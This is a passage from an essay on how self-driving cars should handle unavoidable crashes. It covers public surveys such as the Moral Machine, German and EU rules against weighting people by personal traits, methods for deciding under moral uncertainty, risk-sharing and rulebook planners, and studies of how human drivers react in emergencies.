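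The answers changed when participants thought about their own cars. They imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy a car that would sacrifice them both. The median rating was 19 on a scale of 1 to 100, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers. Participants also disliked a law requiring such sacrifices. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that a law meant to minimise deaths could therefore increase deaths by putting people off a safer technology.

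A designer who wants to follow public opinion has to decide which of these opinions to follow. The same people approved of the self-sacrificing car, wanted others to buy it, did not want it themselves and opposed making it compulsory. Bonnefon and colleagues also note that the public feeling they measured may not last, as the debate was new. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) urges caution about drawing early conclusions from such surveys.

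The Moral Machine, a website launched in June 2016, was far larger. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes how the site showed visitors pictures of unavoidable crashes, usually in sessions of 13. For each crash, visitors clicked on the one of two outcomes they preferred. The site varied nine factors, including the potential victims' number, age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were in the car or on foot, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. It collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. More than 2.3 million people took part, according to the manuscript by Awad and colleagues.

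The researchers calculated how much each factor changed the chance that visitors would spare someone, averaged over everything else in the scene. Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. They also showed weaker preferences for sparing women over men and executives over homeless people.

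The researchers then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by the similarity of their answers, which produced three clusters:

- The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries.
- The Eastern cluster contains countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Pakistan, and its respondents had a much weaker preference for sparing the young.
- The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some places with French ties. Its respondents had a stronger preference for sparing women and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets.

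Respondents in all three had about the same weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers. This slightly supports braking in the truck case, although the pedestrians in the pictures were crossing the road rather than walking on the pavement.

Awad and colleagues acknowledge that visitors chose to take part, so they may not represent their countries, and that the pictures showed every death as certain. Later critics objected that visitors had to choose a victim and could not answer that a car should ignore age or status. In 2020 the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported that most people wanted equal treatment when given that option. Researchers have since changed their study designs. For example, *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), an experiment on how groups discuss such a dilemma with an AI teammate, includes an option to treat all lives equally.

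### Why a majority cannot settle it

Three of the Moral Machine researchers, with other colleagues, also proposed a way for cars to act on the votes, as LaCroix (2022) recounts in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) explains the calculation. The software scores each option much as a cost function does, except that the weights come from the population's combined preferences and the car takes the option with the highest score. With invented weights of −1.2 for a pedestrian's death and −1 for a passenger's, if swerving were certain to kill a pedestrian and braking were certain to kill a passenger, swerving would score −1.2 and braking −1, so the car would brake. The method gives an answer for any combination of victims, including ones that nobody voted on.

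LaCroix objects that a car's agreement with the votes shows only how closely it matches average opinion, and that using it to measure morality confuses what people think is right with what is right. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) makes a related point about another attempt to derive values from the same data, arguing that the numbers describe what respondents prefer and that any bias in those preferences would go into the cars. *What should AI see?* (2022) warns that following the majority could mean systematic discrimination against vulnerable minorities, while following each individual or region could lead to moral relativism.

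The Moral Machine's results support these objections. Respondents preferred to spare executives over homeless people, but hardly anyone would build a car that does so. A designer who uses the preference for saving more lives and discards the preference for executives is relying on some other standard. That standard, rather than the size of the majority, justifies the choice.

Some philosophers give surveys a larger role. Königs cites Julian Savulescu and two colleagues as more positive about the Moral Machine. They treat public attitudes as one input to moral reasoning, to be checked against principles and theories. This is reasonable, but it means the survey alone does not provide the answer. Surveys are better evidence of which policies people will accept than of which policies are right. Awad and colleagues say that public preferences should not necessarily decide policy, but that people's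 willingness to buy the cars and tolerate them on the road will depend on the rules.

### The German commission

In 2016 the German transport minister appointed a committee, led by former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, to write ethical guidelines. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) had fourteen members, including philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a Catholic bishop and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. Three of its twenty rules deal directly with crash dilemmas.

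Under rule 7, human life has priority over animals and property. The members had some trouble even with this simple ranking, because a car that hits a road tanker to avoid injuring someone could cause an oil spill, and damage to a power grid could put a whole city at risk. They adopted the rule anyway because it is technically feasible and has the greatest potential to reduce accidents in most cases.

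Rule 8 covers "genuine" dilemmas, such as a choice between one human life and another. The Commission states that these decisions depend on the actual situation, including unpredictable behaviour by the people in it, so designers cannot standardise them or program them to be "ethically unquestionable". One reason is that judging a driver afterwards differs from writing a rule beforehand, as Kirchmair also argues.

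The Commission also worried about freedom. It imagined a driver on a hillside road who comes upon children playing and must choose between going over the edge and risking killing them. In a self-driving car, a programmer has already made that choice for him, so even if it is correct, someone else has decided whether he should die. This concern is strongest where the car would sacrifice its occupant. It does not show that an occupant may have the car endanger a pedestrian to protect himself.

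Rule 9 forbids any distinction by personal features such as age, sex or physical condition. It also forbids setting victims off against one another, yet allows that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". The Commission explains this apparent inconsistency by timing. Before a crash, nobody knows who the victims will be, so a program that reduces everyone's risk equally is in everyone's interest, even that of the people it later harms. Vaccination can likewise be in the interest of the few people who suffer a serious reaction. Once particular people are in danger, however, a car may not sacrifice one of them to save several others. The members could not fully agree about cases in which several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many to save, and they recommended further study.

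The condition that everyone's risk must fall equally is hard to meet. Suppose that swerving in truck cases saves four car occupants a year in some city and kills one pedestrian. Someone who rides and walks equally is safer as a result, but someone who never travels by car takes on extra risk and gets none of the benefit. The vaccination comparison therefore fails for the truck case, although it may work for software that brakes earlier and makes everyone safer.

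Under the last principle in Rule 9, which applies more directly to the truck case, people who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who do not. The occupant has chosen to travel by car and the pedestrian is only walking past, so the car should brake. The Commission adds that occupants have no general duty to sacrifice themselves for others. It thus gave fairly clear guidance on the truck case, although in Rule 8 it had denied that anyone could program such decisions beyond question. The guidance is less clear for a cyclist, or for a pedestrian who has just stepped off the kerb. Königs agrees that involvement matters but finds it hard to say who counts as involved.

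### Whether moral judgement can become a rule

In a 2015 paper mainly about autonomous weapons, the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made a more general version of the claim in rule 8. They argued that moral judgement is not codifiable, meaning that no list of rules can capture it. On their view, good judgement requires abilities such as moral imagination and recognising that a fact matters morally, which a machine that follows rules lacks.

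The road tanker shows why this is plausible. "Hit property rather than people" is usually a good rule, but it fails when the property is a tanker full of oil. A designer can add an exception for tankers and another for the power grid, but there will still be cases nobody has thought of. Each time, a person recognises that the rule has gone wrong without consulting another rule. Roff comes close to this view when she writes that the right action for a self-driving car depends heavily on context and that an engineer may be unable to know it in advance.

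One reply is that some moral theories are short enough to write down. A utilitarian can state the whole of morality in a sentence and say that exceptions such as the tanker come from misjudging the consequences. This reply will persuade only people who already accept utilitarianism. Others reject the theory partly because it permits the car to swerve in every row of the table above.

Another reply is that a neural network can learn patterns that nobody could write down. But designers still need to recognise good behaviour to train the network, and LaCroix points out that morally difficult situations may have no obviously correct answers to train it on.

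A better reply is that a collision policy does not have to capture all of moral judgement. The planner in the truck case has a few possible paths and some rough estimates. It has no information about whether the pedestrian has children or whether the truck driver is having a heart attack, so exceptions that depend on such facts cannot affect which path it selects. Like the training set that Basl and Behrends's first programmer wanted, a policy can be the best available even though it will sometimes produce the wrong result.

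The uncodifiability argument therefore supports premise 2 only if the "right" collision policy must give the right result in every possible crash. There is probably no such policy for anyone to know. If the right policy is instead the one best justified as a general rule, the argument leaves open whether designers can find it.

### What is agreed and what is not

The Commission, Königs and the Moral Machine's respondents all put human life before animal life. The Commission also puts people before property, which is controversial only in unusual cases like the tanker. None of these sources seriously defends choosing victims by sex or social status, although survey respondents did so. There is less agreement about age. Lawlor and the Commission reject it as a ground for choosing, and Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving bans weighing people by personal features. But Königs lists age among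 the questions on which ethicists disagree, and sparing the young is one of the strongest preferences in the Moral Machine data.

None of these points decides the truck case, where both possible victims are human and the car may have no other information about them. With one occupant and one pedestrian, the case for braking is fairly strong. Lawlor's safe spaces, Königs's principle about shifting risks and the end of rule 9 all support braking for much the same reason, which is that people who travel by car should not protect themselves by endangering bystanders. Harm minimisation and Leben's rule still favour swerving if the occupant's risk is much larger than the pedestrian's.

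With five occupants and a 1 per cent risk to the pedestrian, far fewer people would insist on braking. Somewhere between these cases, the benefit of swerving may justify the risk to the pedestrian, but the theories, the surveys and the Commission give no way to locate that point. Premise 2 is an exaggeration if it means that designers know nothing about which policies are wrong. But it is true that they don't know how much risk a car may impose on a bystander to save its occupants, which is the number the planner needs.

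## Writing a collision policy without knowing the right answer

A designer who does not know how much risk a car should be allowed to impose on a bystander still has to give the planner a number, or train a network that will behave as if it had one. European law narrows her choice by excluding some collision policies, and philosophers have developed ways to choose among the rest without knowing which moral view is true. Engineers have built several kinds of software that carry out such a choice.

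### What the law excludes

Germany was the first country to pass a law on crash dilemmas. An amendment to its Road Traffic Act took effect in July 2021. According to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2021), it allows cars without a driver in approved operating areas, as long as a human "technical supervisor" can deactivate them from outside. Section 1e of the act, in the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), the justice ministry's current edition, requires every such car to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

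- It aims to avoid and reduce damage.
- If it cannot avoid damaging one legally protected interest or another, it takes account of how important each is, and human life has the highest priority.
- If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it gives no further weight to personal characteristics.

The conditions follow the German ethics commission's rules, but lawmakers left out the rule that mattered most for the truck case, which forbids people who create traffic risks from sacrificing those who do not. In an explanatory memorandum, the Bundestag's *Drucksache 19/27439*, the government argued for keeping the law general because any list of dilemmas judged in advance would have gaps. It argued that an abstract rule could at least set a framework for the programmers' parameters.

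An ordinance of June 2022 goes further. Annex 1 of the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022) requires a car to avoid collisions whenever it can do so by emergency braking or by a swerve that endangers nobody. The annex also covers a case very like that of the truck, in which a car can avoid a collision that threatens its occupants' lives only by endangering other road users or uninvolved third parties. The car may not then rank the protection of those people below that of its occupants.

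Let k again stand for how many times worse it is to kill the pedestrian than to let the truck kill the occupant. The ordinance in effect forbids any k below 1, so a designer who picks 1, 3 or 50 obeys this clause. Suppose braking gives the occupant a 30 per cent risk of death and swerving gives the pedestrian a 20 per cent risk. A car with k set at 1 swerves and a car with k set at 3 brakes, but neither ranks the pedestrian below the occupant. The sentence about harmless swerves only specifies when a car must swerve, so it doesn't rule out harmful swerves, though a lawyer might argue that it does.

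The ordinance also requires the car to detect the people, animals and objects around it, predict their movements, weigh the risks and then brake or swerve. The only number it gives for this is a maximum deceleration of 10 m/s², which the software must assume for moving vehicles. That is cautious for a car ahead, which might stop suddenly, but generous for an oncoming loaded truck.

Kirchmair objects that these rules leave the hardest choice to manufacturers. The act neither forbids nor requires a car to kill one person to save several. He thinks companies should not make that choice, because the European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to protect life. He writes that if software is to follow a law, "we have to put numbers in the law".

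Most German legal scholars read the constitution's guarantee of human dignity as a strict ban on offsetting lives against each other, and the ethics commission cited a 2006 Federal Constitutional Court judgment about shooting down hijacked passenger planes. In arguing for what the law should require, Kirchmair replies that shooting down a plane means deliberately killing the people on board, whereas a planner compares probabilities of harm to people nobody can identify in advance. He also builds on the commission's own point that the victims are unknown beforehand. Since road users all face similar dangers, he argues, each has reason to want the larger group protected.

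This is a good argument about two groups of people on the road. Like the commission's vaccination comparison, it is weaker for a pedestrian who never travels by car. It also gives no guidance when one life is at risk on each side.

The European Union has a similar clause in Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. Annex II bans any weighting of people by personal characteristics when a risk to one life or another is unavoidable. The protection of people outside the vehicle also "shall not be subordinated" to that of people inside. Under the same annex, designers should take the vulnerability of road users into account.

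It is not obvious how a designer can account for vulnerability without using personal characteristics. A planner can allow for the fact that a pedestrian is more vulnerable than a belted occupant because she has no car around her. But an eighty-year-old pedestrian is also more vulnerable than a twenty-year-old, and estimating her chances of survival from her age would mean using a personal characteristic. The safest reading is probably to treat everyone on foot as an average pedestrian. Leben's survival rule would then lose part of its purpose, because it could no longer favour the frailest person.

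*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026. It added technical requirements for automated valet parking, as a step towards approving such cars in unlimited numbers, and left the dilemma clause unchanged. In 2023, Kirchmair found no federal or state rule on dilemmas in the United States.

### Choosing while unsure which view is true

Suppose a designer working within these limits is undecided between two moral views. On view A, the car should minimise expected harm and count everyone equally, so k is 1. On view B, harm to an uninvolved person counts three times as much, so k is 3. She finds A somewhat more convincing and gives it a credence (degree of belief) of 0.6, leaving 0.4 for B. As before, braking gives the occupant a 0.3 risk of death and swerving gives the pedestrian a 0.2 risk.

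Bhargava and Kim (2017), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Moral Uncertainty*, suggest handling moral uncertainty much as engineers handle uncertainty about facts. The designer scores each action on each moral view, multiplies each score by her credence in that view, and adds up the results for each action.

| Action | Score on view A | Score on view B | Weighted by credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
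| Swerve | −0.20 | −0.60 | −0.36 |

The score for swerving is 0.6 × (−0.20) + 0.4 × (−0.60) = −0.36. The car therefore brakes, although the designer thinks the view in favour of swerving is more likely to be true. Braking scores higher because it is worse than swerving by only 0.1 if A is true, while swerving is worse than braking by 0.3 if B is true.

She does not need to know her credences exactly. If p is her credence in B, swerving scores −(0.2 + 0.4p), which equals the score for braking when p is 0.25. The car should swerve if p is lower than that and brake if it is higher. Designers whose credences in B range from 0.3 to 0.9 could therefore agree on braking without agreeing about ethics.

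The calculation also produces the single number that a planner needs, the credence-weighted average of the two values of k. This is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8, so the car swerves only if the occupant's risk is more than 1.8 times the pedestrian's. Here the ratio is 1.5, so the car does not swerve. With the earlier risks of 0.4 and 0.1, the ratio was 4, and the car would have swerved even if the designer had been certain of B.

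Many philosophers doubt that anyone can add up scores from different moral views in this way. View B sets only a ratio, with harm to an uninvolved person counting as three times as bad. The designer multiplied the pedestrian's risk by three, but she could have divided the occupant's risk by three instead. That would leave view B's ranking of the two actions unchanged but reverse the policy. On view B, braking would score −0.10 and swerving −0.20. Weighted by the same credences, braking would score −0.22 overall and swerving −0.20, so the car would swerve. It would brake only if her credence in view B were above 0.5.

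A designer can sometimes settle the scale of a view such as B by asking why she finds it plausible. If she thinks bystanders have a special claim not to be harmed, on top of the one everybody has, then multiplying the pedestrian's risk fits. If she thinks people who choose to travel by car give up part of their claim, then shrinking the occupant's risk fits better.

Averaging multipliers will not work for every view. Under Lawlor's rule against swerving into a safe space, almost nothing could justify the swerve, so no multiplier expresses the rule well. Suppose the designer represents it as a multiplier of 1,000 and gives it a credence of only 0.01, with the rest on view A. The average k is then about 11, so a view she hardly believes would determine the decision in almost every case.

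Two other methods avoid comparing scores. One is to act on the view with the highest credence, which here means swerving. But the result depends on how finely the designer divides the views. If she notices that A comes in two versions and gives each 0.3, B has the highest credence and the car brakes. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, prefer to rescale the views so that each has the same overall spread of scores. If she applied that to these two actions alone, the car would always follow the view with more credence, so here it would swerve.

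The unresolved philosophical dispute affects fewer cases than one might expect. Both views favour braking if the occupant's risk is lower than the pedestrian's, and both favour swerving if it is more than three times as high. The designer needs a method for combining the views only when the occupant's risk is between one and three times the pedestrian's. If she also gave some credence to a view like Lawlor's, the disputed range would have almost no upper limit, and much of the argument about passengers and bystanders concerns cases in that range.

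### Planners that share out risk

Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, argued in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016) that designers should treat crash ethics as part of risk management. The software estimates the expected harm of each manoeuvre, and the designers decide openly how much of that risk each person may bear. Because the same calculation runs on ordinary journeys, engineers can study it without waiting for a dilemma.

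When the car passes between a cyclist and an oncoming truck, its policy determines how risk is divided between the cyclist and the car's occupant. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that passing close to the cyclist gives the cyclist an 8 in 10 million risk of serious harm and the occupant a 1 in 10 million risk, while passing wide gives each of them a 5 in 10 million risk. A planner that minimises total risk passes close, because 9 is less than 10. A planner that minimises the highest individual risk passes wide, because 5 is less than 8. A planner that equalises the risks also passes wide.

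*An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2023) describes a planner that uses all three of these ideas and two more. The planner generates many possible paths and estimates each affected person's risk on each path, measured as expected harm. It excludes paths that exceed a limit on acceptable risk for any person. It then gives each remaining path a penalty based on the total risk, the risk to the worst-off person, how unequal the risks are, and who is responsible for the danger. Geisslinger and colleagues showed the planner's behaviour in selected scenes, analysed the effects of the principles in 2,000 simulated scenes, and published the code.

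In the truck case, three principles that often conflict all support mounting the pavement. Swerving produces a lower total risk (0.2 against 0.3), exposes the worst-off person to less risk, and narrows the gap between the two people's risks. The risk limit is unlikely to help, because 20 and 30 per cent would both exceed any limit a designer could defend, and the planner would need a fallback.

The remaining principle is responsibility. If the designers count only breaches of traffic rules, the truck driver is responsible and the occupant and pedestrian are not. The responsibility term favours the pedestrian only if the designers treat travelling by car as taking on some responsibility for its dangers. Combining several principles makes the planner less dependent on any one of them, but in this case who is hit depends on how the designers define responsibility and how much weight they give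 it.

A simulation can show that a planner distributes risk according to its weights and reveal side effects, such as a car so cautious that it blocks traffic, but not whether the weights are right. In 2023, Kirchmair and the philosopher Norbert Paulo responded to this line of work by calling for more precise legal rules in place of ethical guidelines.

Dianzhao Li and Ostap Okhrin used a similar measure of risk to train driving software in *Learning to Drive Ethically* (2025). The software learns by reinforcement in a simulator, where it is penalised for this risk in addition to receiving the usual scores for driving well. Dangerous moments are rare, so Li and Okhrin made the software replay high-risk events more often during training to keep it from learning mostly about uneventful driving. A conventional controller then turns the learned decisions into smooth steering and braking.

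In simulations built from recorded traffic, the system put less risk on other road users than the comparison methods did, while still driving comfortably. This is better evidence about everyday risk than about the truck case. One of the two programmers in Basl and Behrends's example feared that training on rare emergencies would spoil ordinary driving. The result also answers that concern, though only in simulation and for one system.

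### Ranked rules

A weighted sum can let comfort outweigh some danger if the designers choose the weights badly. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi and colleagues (2019) ranked rules instead, using a method they developed at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company. Each rule in a rulebook measures how badly a path violates it, with zero meaning no violation. The designers then state which rules take priority over others, and they may leave some pairs unranked.

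The software rates one path at least as good as another if, for every rule on which the first path does worse, it does better on a higher-ranked rule. A car may therefore cross a lane marking to avoid hitting someone, because the rule against hitting people ranks above the rule about markings, and better lane-keeping cannot make up for a collision.

A rulebook for the truck case might have one rule about harm to people outside the car and another about harm to its occupants. The designers could arrange them in four ways:

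- If harm to people outside ranks higher, the car brakes.
- If harm to occupants ranks higher, the car swerves. German and EU rules both forbid this ranking.
- If the designers merge the two into one rule about total harm, the car swerves, because 0.2 is less than 0.3.
- If they leave the two rules unranked, neither action is better than the other.

Leaving the rules unranked is the most honest way to record that nobody knows the answer, and it lets regulators see the gap. But the car still has to do something. A lower rule, such as keeping off the pavement, cannot break the deadlock, because only a higher-ranked rule can excuse a violation. The designers have to rank the rules or specify another way to choose. Otherwise, the choice may depend on something arbitrary, such as which path the software examined first.

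Strict ranking also has a drawback. If harm to people outside always comes first, the car must let its occupant face a 90 per cent risk of death to spare a pedestrian a risk of one in a million. Designers can soften this by ignoring violations below some threshold, but then they need to choose the threshold. Still, it may be easier to agree that a one-in-a-million risk is negligible than to agree on a complete set of weights.

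Helou and colleagues (2021) tested a driving rulebook against people's preferences in *The Reasonable Crowd*. They took 92 traffic scenarios, each with several ways of driving through it, and asked annotators which of two drives they preferred. Experts wrote and ranked 14 rules without using the annotators' answers. The rulebook predicted those answers nearly as well as models trained on them, and it was much easier to read. The cases where it disagreed with the annotators also suggested improvements to the rules. This is encouraging for ordinary driving, where people's preferences are a reasonable guide to good manners, but it does not show how to rank an occupant's life against a pedestrian's.

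### The duties drivers already have

The Stanford engineer J. Christian Gerdes has tried to take the rankings from obligations that society already recognises. In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles* (2015), he and Sarah Thornton translated ethical ideas into the mathematics of vehicle control. A strict duty becomes a constraint, which the planner may not violate, while a goal that can give way to other goals becomes a cost, which the planner weighs against other costs. They proposed that a car should not hit pedestrians or cyclists, should not hit other vehicles unless it must to avoid hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and should not hit other objects unless it must to obey the first two rules. Under this ranking, the car hits the truck rather than the pedestrian.

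If every possible path hits someone, no path satisfies a constraint against hitting people, and the software finds no solution. Engineers usually deal with this by replacing the strict limit with a very large penalty. The duty then becomes a weight, and how high they set it determines what happens when two duties conflict.

In later work with legal scholars, Gerdes relied more directly on the law. Road users owe one another a duty of care, which traffic codes and court decisions define in some detail. When the truck driver crosses the line, she breaches her duty to the people in the car. The car should do what it reasonably can to avoid the collision or make it less severe, but it still owes a duty to the pedestrian, so it should brake and stay off the pavement.

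This approach has an advantage over the others because designers do not have to know which moral theory is true or persuade the public of their own view. The public already lives under these duties, and courts can interpret them. The approach also leads to roughly the same result as Lawlor's safe spaces, but on less controversial grounds.

The law gives less guidance than one might hope, though. It requires drivers to take reasonable care, which permits some risk to bystanders, since otherwise nobody could drive past a school. If the car held five people and swerving posed a 1 per cent risk to the pedestrian, a court might find the swerve reasonable. Courts have also developed these duties largely by judging drivers after crashes.

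Traffic law can also be too strict in ordinary situations. A car stuck behind a slow cyclist on a road with a solid centre line can either wait indefinitely or briefly cross the line when the road ahead is clear, as most drivers would. *A Human Reasons-based Supervision Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana et al., 2025) proposes adding a supervisor to the planner for such cases. The supervisor checks whether the planned path fits the reasons of the people affected, including the driver's interest in making progress, the cyclist's in being safe and the policymaker's in having the rules obeyed. If the fit is poor, it makes the planner search for another path.

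In simulation, the supervisor prompted the car to replan when its path no longer matched those reasons. The designers still have to express each person's reasons as numbers and decide how poor a match is acceptable. In the truck case, the occupant and the pedestrian each have an overwhelming reason to object to one of the paths, so replanning would help only if a better path existed.

### Learning from people's judgements

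In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) let people's judgements shape the policy directly. Their software takes over when braking can no longer prevent a collision and chooses whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. They wrote 200 such scenes, using 160 for training and 40 for testing. The software receives each scene as a list of 40 numbers, including the car's speed and the number of pedestrians on each path.

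They trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that developers also use for chatbots. People looked at pairs of outcomes and picked the more ethical one. A reward model then learned to give each outcome a score that would predict those choices, using the formula

probability that people prefer X to Y = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of X − score of Y)).

If X scores one point more than Y, the model predicts that people will prefer X about 73 per cent of the time. The driving software was then trained for two million steps, with 70 per cent of its reward coming from the learned score and the rest from basic safety rules.

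Mbrice and colleagues compared the software's choices with the action that would hit the fewest pedestrians, which they call the utilitarian answer. After training with human feedback, the software chose that action in 42.5 per cent of test scenes. When they removed the feedback and rewarded the software directly for driving well, its accuracy peaked at 90.3 per cent. They report that the software trained on feedback favoured self-sacrifice over hitting the fewest people in about half the scenes. They conclude that it had learned ethics as people practise it.

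The experiment supports a much weaker conclusion. Only two people, both from a college population, supplied the preferences, which Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The software also still swerved right but never left, although left was the utilitarian answer in 100 of the 200 scenes. If the two raters disliked steering danger towards someone, they should have disliked it equally on both sides, so a fault in training is at least as likely an explanation. In a caption, Mbrice and colleagues attribute the result to the reward model fitting noise in the preferences, but in their discussion they deny that it is an artefact.

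The score of 90.3 per cent is also less impressive than it looks, because the input includes the number of pedestrians on each path. A few lines of ordinary code could compare the three numbers and find the utilitarian answer every time. A written rule works better when designers already know which rule they want. If they don't, learning from judgements makes sense, but they need many more than two judges and a reason to trust them.

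### How policies go wrong

In October 2016 Christoph von Hugo, a Mercedes manager responsible for driver-assistance safety, told *Car and Driver* that if a car could be sure of saving only one person, it should "save the one in the car". Journalists took this to mean that self-driving Mercedes cars would run over pedestrians to protect their buyers. Within days Daimler, which owned Mercedes, rejected that policy and stated that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh human lives. Kirchmair reports that the German clause against ranking people outside the car below its occupants was a response to the episode and is known as the "Mercedes rule".

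Von Hugo based his reasoning partly on what a carmaker can predict. It can be fairly confident about protecting the person inside the car, who is surrounded by airbags and steel, but can predict much less about what happens outside after a swerve. A planner can reflect that reasoning even if no one at the company endorses his conclusion, because planners routinely give less weight to less certain outcomes.

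Suppose the designer has set k at 1.8 and the detector is 95 per cent sure that the shape on the pavement is a person. The planner multiplies 0.95 by the person's 0.2 risk and by 1.8 and gets 0.34, which exceeds the occupant's risk of 0.30, so the car brakes. If the detector is only 70 per cent sure, the result is 0.25 and the car swerves. Swerving is correct if such shapes turn out to be people seven times out of ten. But if the detector is less confident about children or wheelchair users than about other people, the car takes greater risks with them. It is then weighting people by personal characteristics, which German and EU rules forbid, even though its code doesn't mention age or disability.

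A policy's label can also hide its weights, so a user who knew only the label would expect quite different behavior. The "utilitarian" answers in the Ethical Decision Head count only pedestrians, which gives the people in the car a weight of zero. In the truck case, the utilitarian answer would be to stay on course whether the car held one person or five. The software also has no option to brake, because braking is assumed to have already failed.

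Even a policy with well-chosen weights depends on risk estimates that nobody can make precisely in half a second. If the pedestrian's true risk is 0.20 but the software estimates 0.15, a car with k at 1.8 will swerve when it should brake. A planner that compares hundreds of paths and picks the one with the lowest estimated risk will tend to pick paths whose risk it has underestimated, so the errors do not cancel out. Decision theorists call this the optimiser's curse. It is probably worst for unusual manoeuvres such as mounting a pavement, for which engineers have little crash data.

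As a remedy, the designer could add a safety margin, letting the car leave the road only if the calculation favours swerving by a wide margin, such as a factor of two. The occupant's risk would then have to be 3.6 times the pedestrian's rather than 1.8 times. Braking in the lane by default is a cruder version of this. It gives a designer who leans towards view A a reason to brake in most truck cases, because she can doubt the risk estimates even if she accepts the theory.

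Regulators can also check what a car's policy is. The German Road Traffic Act requires the car's keeper to store data about accidents, near-accidents and unplanned swerves, and the 2022 ordinance lets the licensing authority demand access to a manufacturer's software and algorithms. Real dilemmas are too rare to reveal much, but inspectors could simulate them. They could fix the occupant's risk at 0.3 and raise the pedestrian's step by step until the car stopped swerving. If that happened at 0.1, the policy would be giving harm to the pedestrian three times the weight of harm to the occupant, even if nobody had written that number down.

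## Finding out what human drivers do in emergencies

Defenders of self-driving cars who reply that human drivers just go with their gut are making a claim about behaviour, and researchers have measured a good deal of that behaviour. Drivers may have a collision policy that nobody wrote down if their reactions follow a pattern, but they have nothing like one if their reactions are close to random.

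### Braking late and steering for the gap

Most drivers at first do nothing when an oncoming vehicle enters their lane. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (Muttart, Dinakar and colleagues, 2026) combined simulator results with recordings of real driving. When the other vehicle crossed the centre line 2.5 seconds before impact, drivers began braking about 1.0 second before impact on average. When it crossed about 3.5 seconds before impact, they began braking about 1.3 seconds before, so an extra second of warning produced only about 0.3 seconds more braking.

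Late reactions were associated with avoiding a crash when the other driver steered back into the proper lane, so waiting can be reasonable. But when the other vehicle keeps coming, waiting leaves less time to brake. At the deceleration of 8 m/s² used earlier, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 1.7 seconds to stop, so a driver who brakes for only one second is still travelling at about 21 km/h.

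Part of the delay is reaction time. *Looking for an out* (Johnson, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1991 simulator experiment in which a car pulled out at an intersection and four out of five drivers hit it. Drivers lifted off the accelerator or started steering after about 0.8 seconds and braked after about 1 second. At 50 km/h, a car covers 14 metres in that second.

Once drivers act, they mostly brake. *Steering or braking avoidance response in SHRP2 rear-end crashes and near-crashes* (Sarkar, Hickman and colleagues, 2021) analysed 286 events from an American study that recorded over 3,000 volunteers in everyday traffic. In each event, the driver was closing dangerously on the vehicle ahead. Drivers braked in 255 cases and steered in 31, although a feasible escape path existed in 180 of the 286. Only eight events ended in a crash, so nearly all of these drivers reacted well enough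 to avoid one.

In recordings from instrumented cars, most drivers who crashed had braked or steered first, though doing nothing is not rare. *Crashing Left vs. Right*, which draws on the same volunteers, covers 96 crashes on the left side of the car. Drivers braked and skidded in 33 per cent, braked and steered right in 26 per cent, and did not react in another 26 per cent. Many of these crashes involved animals or turning vehicles. Sarkar and colleagues cite an analysis of American crash records in which 68 per cent of crashes involved no avoidance response. They doubt the figure, because such records depend on witnesses and skid marks, and investigators had coded over 60 per cent of responses as unknown.

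Drivers tend to brake even where steering might work better, according to research summarised in *Interaction of oculomotor and manual behavior*. But they tended to brake and steer together in a test-track study that Mazzae, Barickman and colleagues (2003) ran for the American road safety agency NHTSA and reported in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 5.2/5.3*. The researchers told volunteers that the study was about ordinary driving, and gave them a distance display to watch so that they wouldn't guess the study's purpose. As the volunteers drove through an intersection for the fourth time, a polystyrene foam car slid 1.8 metres into their lane, 2.5 or 3 seconds before they would reach it. Some steered too much, though few left the road.

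Which way drivers steer depends on where they see room. In a simulated head-on conflict that Johnson and colleagues review, 51 per cent of drivers only braked, 33 per cent braked and steered left, and 16 per cent braked and steered right. The oncoming car continued across the lane towards the right, so everyone who steered left escaped and most of the others crashed. Some researchers have called it irrational to steer the way the other vehicle is heading. Johnson and colleagues, who work at Waymo and the University of Leeds, attribute this criticism to hindsight bias, since a driver cannot know whether the other car will keep going or turn back. In their own simulator experiment, drivers reliably took a fairly certain escape path when they had one. When the oncoming car's path made every escape uncertain, they were less decisive and usually crashed.

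Muttart and colleagues' findings about the roadside are the most relevant to the truck case. Drivers steered right if that side was clear, but if there was any obstacle there, they rarely did so and were likely to steer left instead. A typical driver who met the truck would therefore brake late and stay off the pavement because someone was on it, but might swerve into the opposite lane. That would spare the pedestrian but could endanger whoever was following the truck. The finding covers obstacles in general, so it does not show that drivers avoid the pavement for the pedestrian's sake.

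### The truck case in a simulator

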